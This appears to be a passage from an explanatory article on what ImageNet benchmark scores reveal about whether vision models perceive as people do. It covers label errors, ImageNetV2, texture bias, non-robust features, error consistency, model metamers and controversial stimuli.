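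That limit follows from logic alone, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. But the networks that Fort and colleagues trained separately did differ mainly on inputs away from photographs. Two models with equal scores can also disagree about the test pictures. If both are 90% accurate, they could make exactly the same errors, or have no errors in common and disagree on 20% of the pictures.

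### One annotator and 1,500 pictures

The claim that machines had overtaken people on ImageNet rests on one person's error rate of 5.1%. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, this annotator practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, taking about a minute on each. For each picture, the annotator chose five of the 1,000 categories from a list that showed 13 example pictures per category. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 contest, had a higher error rate of 6.8% on the same pictures.

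A second annotator practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%. Almost half of those errors happened because the annotator never considered the correct category. The human error rate therefore depends on how well a person has memorised ImageNet's categories as well as how well they see. Even for the better annotator, 24% of the errors came from overlooking a category, and another 37% were confusions between similar animals, such as breeds of dog. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects and with photographs altered by a colour filter.

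*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94% for six networks combined, 0.16 points below the annotator's. The best single network had an error rate of 5.71% on the validation set. With 1,500 pictures, the standard error of the human figure is about 0.57 points, more than three times the margin, so the comparison could not show whether the networks or the person did better. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits the first win over people to ResNet, the 2015 contest winner, whose error rate of 3.57% beat this annotator's by more than chance would explain.

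Both sides had five guesses per picture, which makes some distinctions trivial. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, point out that ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a model can name all five whenever it detects a turtle. With only one guess, a reasonable answer can be marked wrong. In one of their examples, a photograph of people in wedding clothes with a fence in the background is officially labeled "picket fence", so a model that answers "gown" gets no credit.

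### What the labels reward

These oddities come from the way the dataset was built. Its creators searched the internet for pictures of a category and asked people whether each picture contained it, without having them compare that label with the alternatives. A photograph found by searching for "desk" could also show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, and "desk" would still be the only label counted as correct. Some pairs of categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are impossible to tell apart.

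In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the validation set to find out how much this matters. They used six models to suggest extra labels. They kept the original label for about half of the pictures, where every model agreed with it, and had five people judge the suggestions for each of the other 24,889. They then discarded 3,163 pictures that had no acceptable label, which left 46,837 pictures with 57,553 labels. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of a picture's new labels.

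Each point gained on the original labels came with a gain of about 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the more accurate half. The more accurate models had partly learned to predict which of several valid labels the dataset's creators had used. In the "desktop computer" category, for example, most pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A labeller who recognised everything in these pictures and picked one valid label at random would match the original label 29.9% of the time, while two of the strongest networks matched it 71.1% of the time. A network can hardly get so far above 29.9% without picking up some regularity in how the pictures were collected or labelled, though 29.9% is not an estimate of human accuracy, because people wouldn't pick at random.

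In the same study, when a strong model and the original label disagreed and only one was right by the new labels, it was usually the model. Official accuracy can therefore understate how often people would accept a model's answers, but a model can also raise its score through habits that have nothing to do with seeing.

### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much accuracy depends on the exact source of the pictures. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, with photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and paid workers doing the same task. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures. Every model did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the models, the new score was close to

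new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in per cent.

Recht and colleagues concluded that scores dropped because the new pictures were slightly harder. They could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the pictures they had collected. Chance cannot explain the drop, since the 95% margin of error with 10,000 pictures is at most one point. The results also count against overfitting to the test set, which was plausible because developers had been choosing designs by their scores on the same 50,000 pictures for years. If overfitting were the cause, later models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones, but they gained more (the slope was 1.11), and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

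Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the way the two sets were matched. The replication matched pictures by selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed its category. With few workers per picture, some poor pictures get a high frequency by luck. If the new pool had more poor pictures to begin with, more of them would get into the new test set this way. Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for this, which left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of the drop to pictures with several valid labels.

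If the new pictures were worse, people should also find them harder. Shankar and colleagues tested this on themselves. Five of them trained for the task, then each labelled 1,000 pictures from the old set and 1,000 from the new one, shuffled together. They had a written guide and 100 example pictures per category, and spent a median of 26 seconds per picture. Any valid label counted as correct for both people and models.

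| Labeller | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best model tested | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

Each of the five people's scores changed by less than a point between the two sets, while the models lost between 5 and 8 points even with the more generous labels. With 1,000 pictures per set, a human drop of a point or two could have been missed by chance, but not a drop of six. Some part of the change in the source therefore affected the networks but had almost no effect on trained people.

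The table also shows how much "human accuracy" depends on the categories. Person A did worse than the best model overall but better on objects, because ImageNet has 118 categories of dog, which the people struggled with. The five people tested were highly trained researchers, a small and unusual sample. Three of them had also helped label the test pictures, although they then stayed away from the data for six months. One of the two who had not seen the pictures got the highest score on the original set.

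### The current record

The best model in that 2020 comparison scored 86.4% by the usual single-label measure. Google Research's *Image-Text Pre-training with Contrastive Captioners* reports 91.0% for CoCa, a 2022 model trained on pictures with text. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) raised the record by 0.1 points, to about 91.1%. Progress since then has been slight. In May 2026, the online tracker Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* still ranked CoCa first, though it did not list the slightly higher 2023 result. Models trained only on ImageNet's own training pictures score lower, and the largest model in *ViT-5* (2026) reached 86.0%.

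Label errors may now lower scores as much as the models' own mistakes do. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top models on a set with multiple labels per picture and found that nearly half were not mistakes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that ImageNet's errors carry over into other test sets derived from it. Label errors also affect some models more than others. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled pictures in 625 categories and found that much of the reported weakness of models that handle both text and pictures came from bad labels. A one-point difference near the top of the ranking is therefore weak evidence that one model sees better than another, even though sampling error is much smaller than one point.

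### Texture instead of shape

Cats have a characteristic outline and fur, and the two nearly always occur together in ordinary photographs, so test accuracy cannot show which of them a network relies on. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two cues with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the textures of another. They made images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, in which the outline and the texture indicate different categories.

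A standard ResNet-50 classified a close-up of elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence. When shown an image of a cat with elephant-skin texture, its top answers were "Indian elephant" at 63.9%, "indri" (a lemur) at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%. That left about 0.1% for all other classes, including every kind of cat. Across the experiment, networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified images by texture, while people mostly used shape.

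Geirhos and Michaelis trained another ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of the training pictures repainted so that texture no longer reliably indicates the category. This network learned to rely on shape, so the network's design did not cause the earlier reliance on texture. A network can classify ordinary photographs correctly using either cue, and ordinary training does not favor shape, the cue that people prefer.

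### Small patches in any order

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed that a classifier can do well on ImageNet using only local detail. They modified a ResNet-50 to create BagNet, which examines small square patches of an image one at a time. BagNet scores how strongly each patch suggests each category, then combines the scores without using the patches' positions, so shuffling the patches would not change its answer. It can therefore detect an eye and a patch of fur without being able to check whether the eye is in the right place.

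With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, each about 2% of a standard picture, BagNet had the correct label among its first five guesses 87.6% of the time. Its error rate was 12.4%, compared with 16.4% for AlexNet when it won the 2012 contest. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, each about 0.6% of the picture, BagNet still performed about as well as AlexNet.

BagNet's score shows that a model can beat the 2012 winner without representing an object's overall shape, so a score at that level cannot be evidence that a model represents overall shape. Brendel and Bethge suggest that ordinary deep networks may also work largely by collecting local evidence, only with better tuning. BagNet's score does not establish this, because a network that processes the whole image may use information that BagNet lacks.

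### Patterns people cannot see

Textures and patches are at least visible. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks also rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on natural images but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. For a problem with two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature be any function g that turns a picture into a number. The feature is useful if

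E[ y · g(x) ] > 0

so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for each picture:

E[ min over δ of y · g(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

An invented example shows how such a feature can be both accurate and invisible. Suppose that in cat pictures of CIFAR-10 size, each of the 3,072 pixel values averages 0.01 above or below the midpoint between cats and dogs, in a fixed pattern, and that dog pictures have the opposite pattern. Each value also varies independently between pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Nobody could see a difference of 0.01 under that much variation. But a classifier that adds up all the values with the right signs gets a signal of 0.01 × 3,072, or about 31, against a standard deviation of 0.25 × √3,072, or about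 14. It is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by 8/255 can shift the sum by 96, three times the signal, and make the classifier wrong on all but about one picture in a million.

Pixel values in real photographs are not independent, so whether networks use patterns like this is a matter for experiment. Ilyas and colleagues tested it by training on pictures whose labels look wrong:

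1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Make a small adversarial change, so that a standard network labels the picture as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Store the changed picture with the label "cat", and build a whole training set in this way.
4. Train a new network on this set alone, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

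To a person, the pictures in the training set look mislabelled. The new network still did much better than chance on the ordinary test pictures, which it could not have done if the adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that also appear in real photographs of cats.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) compares two versions of the training set that the team built. In one, the new class was random, so what a person sees in a picture gave no information about its label. In the other, the visible content did predict the label, but in a misleading way. For instance, if every dog gets the label "cat", a network that learns from the visible dogs will label real dogs as cats. Networks still learned to classify real pictures from the hidden patterns, even when the visible content was misleading.

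The experiment does not prove that every adversarial example works like this. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some are "bugs", which cross a badly placed boundary without adding or removing any predictive pattern. The experiment still matters for interpreting benchmark scores because it shows that a network can classify ordinary photographs correctly using patterns that people neither notice nor use. These patterns are predictive because they occur more often in one class than in another.

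### Larger models rely more on shape

Most of these experiments used networks from the 2010s, and the evidence that networks rely on texture is weaker for newer ones. Researchers measure shape bias with pictures like the cat with elephant skin. It is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People score about 96%. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported 87% for a model with 22 billion weights, higher than any earlier model.

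This refutes the claim that neural networks must prefer texture. It is less clear that size made the difference, because the largest models are also trained on far more pictures, and often in a different way. The model also still favors texture more often than people do. When one of the two cues decides the answer, the model goes with texture 13% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

Shape bias also ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose a model sees 100 conflicting pictures and names the shape in 40, the texture in 10 and something unrelated in the other 50. Its shape bias is 80%, even though it named the shape in fewer than half the pictures. Even a score of 96% would describe only a preference between two visible cues in one family of artificial pictures. It would not show whether the model responds to patterns people cannot see, or what label it gives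 to static.

So the move towards shape reduces one known difference between networks and people. Anyone who took texture bias as the main reason to doubt that networks see as people do should now doubt it less. But the models that relied on texture had also scored well on ImageNet, and researchers needed pictures from outside the benchmark to find both the difference and its later reduction.

### What a high score is evidence for

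An observation favours one hypothesis over another only as far as it is likelier under the first than under the second. Let H be the hypothesis that a model perceives as people do, R a rival hypothesis, and E the observation that the model scores at least 90%. Bayes's rule gives

P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [ P(H) / P(R) ] × [ P(E | H) / P(E | R) ]

The first ratio on the right is the odds before the test. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the score changes those odds. If R is the hypothesis that the model sorts photographs badly, E is very unlikely under R, so the score strongly favours H. If R is the hypothesis that the model sorts photographs well by using texture or non-robust features, E is about as likely under R as under H. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the score barely changes the odds.

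With invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 candidate models:

| Kind of model | Before the test | Share that score at least 90% | Left after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives as people do | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Sorts photographs well by other cues | 250 | 80% | 200 |
| Sorts photographs badly | 700 | 1% | 7 |

Of the 252 models that pass, 45 perceive as people do, so the probability of H has risen from 5% to 18%. Nearly all the increase comes from removing the poor models. The odds of H relative to the models that use other cues have risen only from 1 in 5 to 1 in 4.4. More photographs from the same source would measure each model's accuracy more precisely, but would not separate these two groups if both really are that accurate.

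A different kind of test could separate the human-like models from the others. If 90% of the human-like models passed it and only 5% of the others did, about 40 human-like models and 10 others would remain, and the probability of H would be about 80%. This second test needs no more pictures than the first, but they must be pictures on which the rival hypotheses predict different answers.

At the very top of the scale, a higher score can count slightly against H. A model that perceived as people do, and had learned nothing specific to how the dataset was made, would often answer "monitor" or "desk" for a picture officially labelled "desktop computer". The networks that matched the official label 71.1% of the time may have done so by learning something that people looking at the picture would not use. Beyer and colleagues' new labels largely remove this problem, because any valid answer counts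 as correct.

### Why accuracy still counts for something

The rise from 5% to 18% in the example is real evidence, and it can be larger when fewer rival models perform well. In 2010, most known methods of recognising objects were poor, and a score of 90% with a single guess would have ruled them all out. The same score is weaker evidence today because many different models reach it.

Very high scores also make some shortcuts unlikely. BagNet got 87.6% with five guesses, while the OpenCodePapers leaderboard *image classification on imagenet* lists a model with 99.02%. BagNet's error rate is more than twelve times as high, so a model near the top is unlikely to be relying only on unordered patches of the size BagNet uses. No similar accuracy limit is known for non-robust features. A network can have a clean accuracy near 95% even if an attack reduces its accuracy to zero.

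Accuracy also predicts performance on pictures outside the test set. Models ranked in almost the same order on ImageNetV2 as on the original set, and Beyer and colleagues note that methods which improved ImageNet scores have usually helped with other visual tasks. Accuracy is direct evidence for the limited claim that a model will sort ordinary photographs correctly, provided that the photographs come from a similar source.

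Some evidence links better scores to more human-like behaviour. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that more accurate models tended to make errors more like people's, and that non-expert annotators could not, on average, tell the best models' predictions from the official labels. If that holds generally, the likelihood ratio is somewhat above 1 even against rivals that sort photographs well. The same paper found that models got part of their accuracy from features specific to ImageNet that people do not notice, so a model can make human-like errors while still relying on such features.

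A low score is more informative than a high one. In the invented example, 748 models fail the test and only five of them perceive as people do, so failing cuts the probability of H from 5% to 0.7%. Low accuracy on photographs can therefore nearly rule out human-like perception, but more than four in five of the models that pass still perceive in some other way.

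## How human-like perception is defined and tested

To design tests that go beyond benchmark accuracy, researchers have to decide what a model must share with people for its perception to count as human-like.

### Four standards

Researchers can hold a model to any of four standards, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Standard | What has to match | Failure that violates it |
|---|---|---|
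| Same labels | The labels of ordinary photographs | Neither adversarial examples nor fooling images |
| Same errors | Which pictures get a wrong label | Neither, if the test uses ordinary photographs |
| Same invariances | Which changes make no difference | Mainly fooling images |
| Same sensitivities | Which small changes make a difference | Mainly adversarial examples |

An invariance is a change that does not affect a system's output. People call a cat a cat in bright or dim light, so their label is invariant to lighting. A model has an invariance that people lack if it gives the same label to two pictures that people label differently, and a sensitivity that people lack if it gives different labels to two pictures that people label the same.

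A model can meet either of these conditions without the other. A program that answers "cat" to every input never changes its output in response to a change that people ignore, but its output also stays the same when people notice a change. A program that copies its input has no invariances that people lack, because its output changes with every change to the input, including a one-step change in a single pixel value that no person would see.

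A network is more sensitive than people are if an invisible perturbation changes its answer from "cat" to "ostrich". It can also have an invariance that people lack, meaning that it treats images as the same when people see them as different, such as static and a photograph of a lion. The two failures overlap, because the altered cat shares a label with real ostriches, and people would never group them together. A network could have both failures even if it matched people's labels and errors on every photograph in a test set.

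### Failing on the same pictures

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, a measure of how far two observers fail on the same pictures. Both observers label the same pictures, and each answer counts only as right or wrong. Let c_obs be the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share expected by chance is

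c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the largest possible amount:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Error consistency is 1 if the errors coincide exactly, 0 if they overlap only as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less than chance predicts.

Suppose a person and a network each label 1,000 pictures and each get 100 wrong. By chance they would agree on 82% of the pictures and share 10 errors. Their accuracies are the same in every row of this table:

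| Shared errors | Pictures on which they agree | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | −0.11 |
| 10 | 82.0% | 0 |
| 16 | 83.2% | 0.07 |
| 40 | 88.0% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 100% | 1 |

Geirhos and colleagues used data from experiments in which people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 broad categories. On pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as the cat with elephant skin, κ averaged 0.331 between people and was 0.068 between people and a standard ResNet-50. If two observers were each 90% accurate, which was not the accuracy in that experiment, they would share about 40 of every 100 errors each made at the first value and about 16 at the second. Networks were far more similar to each other, with a κ of 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system.

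The measure has two weaknesses. It ignores what the wrong answers were, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a network that calls it a truck count as agreeing. It also depends on how similar the two accuracies are. If a person is right on 72% of the pictures and a model on 90%, κ cannot exceed 0.44, even if the person misses every picture the model misses. κ is always zero for a model that makes no errors.

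*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low consistency in the 2020 results to such gaps in accuracy. In a set of recordings from monkeys' brains, the average κ was 0.13 between networks and brains, 0.23 between networks, and 0.22 between monkeys. Networks still resembled brains less than brains resembled each other, but they were no longer unusually similar to one another.

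### How current models score

The model-vs-human benchmark combines 17 experiments with 200-millisecond glimpses. Its pictures include silhouettes, sketches, and photographs with added noise or inverted colours. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, give these scores:

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
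| Average person | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B (22 billion weights) | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |

Earlier researchers had suggested that Imagen did well because it had learned to generate images. Wolff and colleagues noticed that it also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Without retraining OpenCLIP, they raised its κ from 0.28 to 0.35 by shrinking its input images to that size and enlarging them again, and to 0.37 by applying a suitable blur.

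They explain the improvement by noting that the eye's optics and the first stages of visual processing weaken fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, whereas a network receives every pixel. A filter based on measurements of human contrast sensitivity worked almost as well as the best blur, with a κ of 0.365. So much of the difference between people's errors and OpenCLIP's came from the information each received, rather than from how they interpreted it. This explanation applies to brief glimpses, since people see more fine detail when they look for longer.

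The human figure of 0.43 is an average of comparisons between individuals. A model could in principle exceed it by following the group's typical pattern of errors exactly, because each person departs from that pattern in their own way. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible score on the benchmark is 0.674.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) points out that some distortions used in such tests are so severe that people no longer agree with each other, so the results cannot show whether a model is like them. The study therefore graded distortions by how much they changed people's behaviour. Models that process both pictures and text agreed with people most consistently across the range of distortions. Vision transformers were closer to people than convolutional networks were under milder distortions, but less close under stronger ones. No model agreed with people nearly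 as much as people agreed with each other.

### Model metamers

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly the same colour, because they stimulate the eye's three kinds of colour sensor equally. Vision scientists call them metamers, and the existence of such pairs helped them work out what colour vision discards. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to models. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same internal activations in a model as a given natural image but may look quite different to a person. They made one as follows:

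1. Run a photograph through the network and record its activations, a, at one stage.
2. Run an image of random noise through the same network and record its activations, a′, at that stage.
3. Keep the weights fixed and change the noise image's pixel values by gradient descent to reduce ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖, the relative difference between the activations.
4. Accept the result only if its activations match the photograph's far better than those of random pairs of training pictures match each other, and the network gives both the same label.

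Later stages receive only the output of the matched stage, so they match too. Earlier stages can differ.

Any network that turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 class scores must have a huge number of metamers, which are different images that receive the same scores. For changes small enough that the network behaves linearly, an image can change in at least 149,528 independent directions without changing any score. Human vision also discards a lot of information, so having many metamers is not a fault in itself. The test is whether people recognise the same kind of object in the metamer as in the original photograph.

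Feather and colleagues deliberately did not require the two images to look identical. A person might notice a difference in brightness that doesn't affect what the object is, and a model trained only to name objects need not preserve that difference.

### What people saw in them

The first experiment used five networks trained on ImageNet. Twenty-two people sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. People recognised fewer metamers from later stages and were close to chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The networks still recognised their own metamers as well as they recognised the photographs. Five networks trained on larger datasets produced the same pattern with another 21 people.

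Training with category labels was not what made the late-stage metamers unrecognisable, because four networks that had learned without labels also had unrecognisable ones. Training on repainted pictures, which makes networks rely less on texture, did not make the metamers more recognisable.

Metamers from all five adversarially trained networks in the main comparison were easier for people to recognise than those from standard networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. But late-stage metamers from the adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. The test also overstates how recognisable the metamers were, because people chose from 16 options and can often pick the right one even when an image is badly distorted.

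Robustness itself does not seem to make metamers recognisable. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of that came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the others. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution, and the other had first layers that imitated the primate visual cortex. People found the first network's metamers much easier to recognise.

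A network can be robust and still fail the metamer test because robustness requires the network to keep its label when people see no difference between two images, while the metamer test requires people to keep their label when the network's activations don't differ. Feather and colleagues point out that a program that outputs its input unchanged would pass the metamer test, so passing it is weak evidence on its own.

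### Each network's own blind spots

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50, just as people did. Across 219 stages of many visual networks, the stages whose metamers people recognised best also produced the metamers that other networks recognised best. Much of what makes a metamer unrecognisable is therefore specific to the network that produced it.

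People might also have individual blind spots of this kind. Nobody can check by the same method, because generating a person's metamers would require measuring their brain activity in more detail than is currently possible. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to training and design greatly reduced these blind spots in networks, so a recognition system need not have them. This shows that a system can have fewer blind spots, but not how many a person has.

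If the peculiarities belong to single networks, many of them should disappear when an image has to be a metamer for several networks at once. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by adjusting one image to match several networks in turn, ten steps at a time. With four convolutional networks, the metamers remained recognisable even when made from a stage 80% of the way through each network. The networks used as judges classified late-stage metamers with an average accuracy of about 42%, compared with less than 20% in most of the team's earlier experiments. Groups of standard vision transformers did not produce recognisable late-stage metamers.

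The accuracy figures come from other networks, not from people. The strong correlation that Feather and colleagues found suggests that people would also recognise these images better, but it doesn't show by how much.

### A search that finds more recognisable images

Metamers that start from noise often still look like noise, because gradient descent stops once the activations match. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, used a different search, which needs no gradients. An image generator trained on natural pictures turns 4,096 numbers into an image. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts these numbers to do two things at once:

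- make the image as different as possible from a reference picture at one stage of the network, which may be the pixels themselves, a middle stage or a deep one;
- keep the activation of one chosen output, such as the one for "cup", close to its value for the reference.

Differences in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, those at a middle stage mostly changed texture and colour, and those at a deep stage tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects. These descriptions are the researchers' own impressions, although a simple classifier could also tell the three groups of images apart.

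Twenty-five people then sorted images from a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 into 12 categories. They recognised the adversarially trained network's images better at all three stages. The gap shrank when the search stretched deeper stages, because the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier. From metamers alone, one would expect a standard network's deepest stages to produce the least recognisable images.

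The results differ partly because the methods search for different kinds of images. Metamers are made to match the photograph's activations at a stage as closely as possible, whereas Tausani and colleagues pushed the activations at that stage as far from the photograph's as they could and tried to hold only one output steady. In one set of tests on the adversarially trained network, that output still fell by an average of 34%. Their generator also tends to produce natural-looking images, so this search would seldom find the static-like ones.

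A standard network's invariances therefore include some that people share, and a collection of noisy metamers gives a one-sided picture of them. However, the criterion for human-like perception requires people to recognise every image that the network treats as equivalent, so the unrecognisable images that Feather and colleagues found still count against the network even if others are recognisable.

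### Which changes people notice

Robust accuracy measures whether a model ignores perturbations too small to change a person's label, which is one part of the same-sensitivities standard. Testing whether people ever respond to the same perturbations requires separate experiments.

In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) directly measured how large a change to a picture has to be before people notice it. Participants saw a reference picture and an altered copy in random order, then saw one of them again and said which it was. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds. Software generated new pictures during the experiment and adjusted the size of the change based on the participants' answers.

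The team took the directions of change from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For an early, a middle and a late stage of the network, they summarised each picture by texture statistics, which record how strongly pairs of the network's visual features occur together. They then found independent directions in which those statistics vary across ImageNet pictures. People were less sensitive to changes in early-stage statistics than in late-stage ones, and the team concludes that the network matches human vision less well in its early processing.

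This sensitivity result can be consistent with that of Feather and colleagues, who found the mismatch with human perception at the late stages. A network's early stages can keep almost everything that people use, and so produce recognisable metamers, while still registering differences that people miss. Those stages would then have extra sensitivities compared with people, but no extra invariances. The sensitivity result comes from one network and from texture statistics, so it may not hold for other designs or for changes in shape.

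### Pictures built to make models disagree

A controversial stimulus is an image made so that two models confidently disagree about what it shows. If one model classifies the image as a lion and the other as a race car, both with high confidence, at most one can match a person's answer, so researchers can use human answers to compare the models.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte used this method in 2020 on networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Reznik, Sipper, Lapid and Golan, people's judgments tended to match the adversarially trained network's when it was paired with a standard one. When both networks were adversarially trained, people often saw nothing recognizable in the images. A disagreement about such an image is hard to interpret, because ordinary classifiers have to choose a class even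 when no object is present.

Reznik and colleagues avoided most of this problem by searching only among the outputs of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. They tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, with robust accuracies from 42.2% to 62.3% at a limit of 4/255. For a pair of models f and g and a pair of classes A and B, an evolutionary algorithm adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator to minimise

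−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

This sum is close to zero only if f is nearly certain of A and g is nearly certain of B. The team produced three images for each combination of the six model pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, for a total of 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 images, so every image had ten judgements. For each image, they chose between the two classes and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

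People mostly agreed about the images. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine viewers 85.0–86.8% of the time. The four models matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time on images built to target them. The models did no better on images where all ten people agreed, or when people said they were certain.

The design forces the four models' average agreement with people to be about 50%, however human-like they are. The two targeted models always favour opposite classes, and the person has to choose one of the two, so exactly one model agrees with each choice. The design did not determine how the agreement would be divided among the models. Reznik and colleagues calculate that if one model had categorised the images as people do, it would have scored about 86% and the other three well below 50%. The scores near 50% show that none of the four was much closer to people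 than the others, but they do not measure how far the whole group was from people.

Models that the search had not targeted are better for that purpose. Each of the original four models matched people's choices 64.6–72.0% of the time on images built from pairs of the other three. Seventeen further robust classifiers averaged 67.3%. Two people who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the 17 classifiers' agreement with people exceeded chance by about 55% as much as a second person's did.

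The 14-point gap is well outside the margin of error, but it probably overstates how far robust classifiers generally are from people. Reznik and colleagues selected images on which robust classifiers disagree, and the 17 extra models are also robust classifiers. Two of those models agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, about as often as either agreed with a person. Nobody selected images to divide people in the same way. A fair comparison would also include images aimed at individual viewers, which no one can yet build.

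Even so, the images all contained object-like forms, and people usually agreed about what they were. Adversarial training constrains a network's labels only within a small distance of its training pictures, and these images could be much farther away. Robust networks have lower-dimensional class regions than standard ones, but the boundaries between those regions evidently still differ from people's.

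### Does likeness rise with accuracy?

There is evidence on both sides. Geirhos and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks that categorised objects better also predicted the firing of neurons better. In their own comparison of 16 networks trained on ImageNet, the answer depended on the pictures:

| Pictures | As ImageNet accuracy rises, error consistency with people |
|---|---|
| Silhouettes | Rises |
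| Line drawings | Shows no clear change |
| Conflicting shape and texture | Shows no clear change |
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | Falls |

Only two people supplied the answers for the ordinary photographs, so that result is the least secure.

Measures of likeness also disagree with one another. At the time, CORnet-S had the best score on Brain-Score, a benchmark that includes how well a network's activations predict neurons' responses. But on the pictures with conflicting cues, its error consistency with people was 0.066, slightly below the 0.080 of AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network. Feather and colleagues found no reliable link between how well networks predicted neural responses and how recognisable their metamers were.

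More recent work mostly weakens the case that higher accuracy makes networks more human-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found that networks trained on richer datasets matched monkeys' brains less well. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, neither clean nor robust accuracy predicted which of the 17 extra models would agree with people. With so few models, though, only a correlation of about 0.5 or more would have been statistically significant.

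*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) scores every answer twice, once for accuracy and once for agreement with people. For silhouettes, the human answer is the most common answer from ten people, whether or not it is correct. If most people mistake the silhouette of a bear for a dog, a model that answers "bear" gains accuracy but loses agreement. The two scores diverged in the paper's tests.

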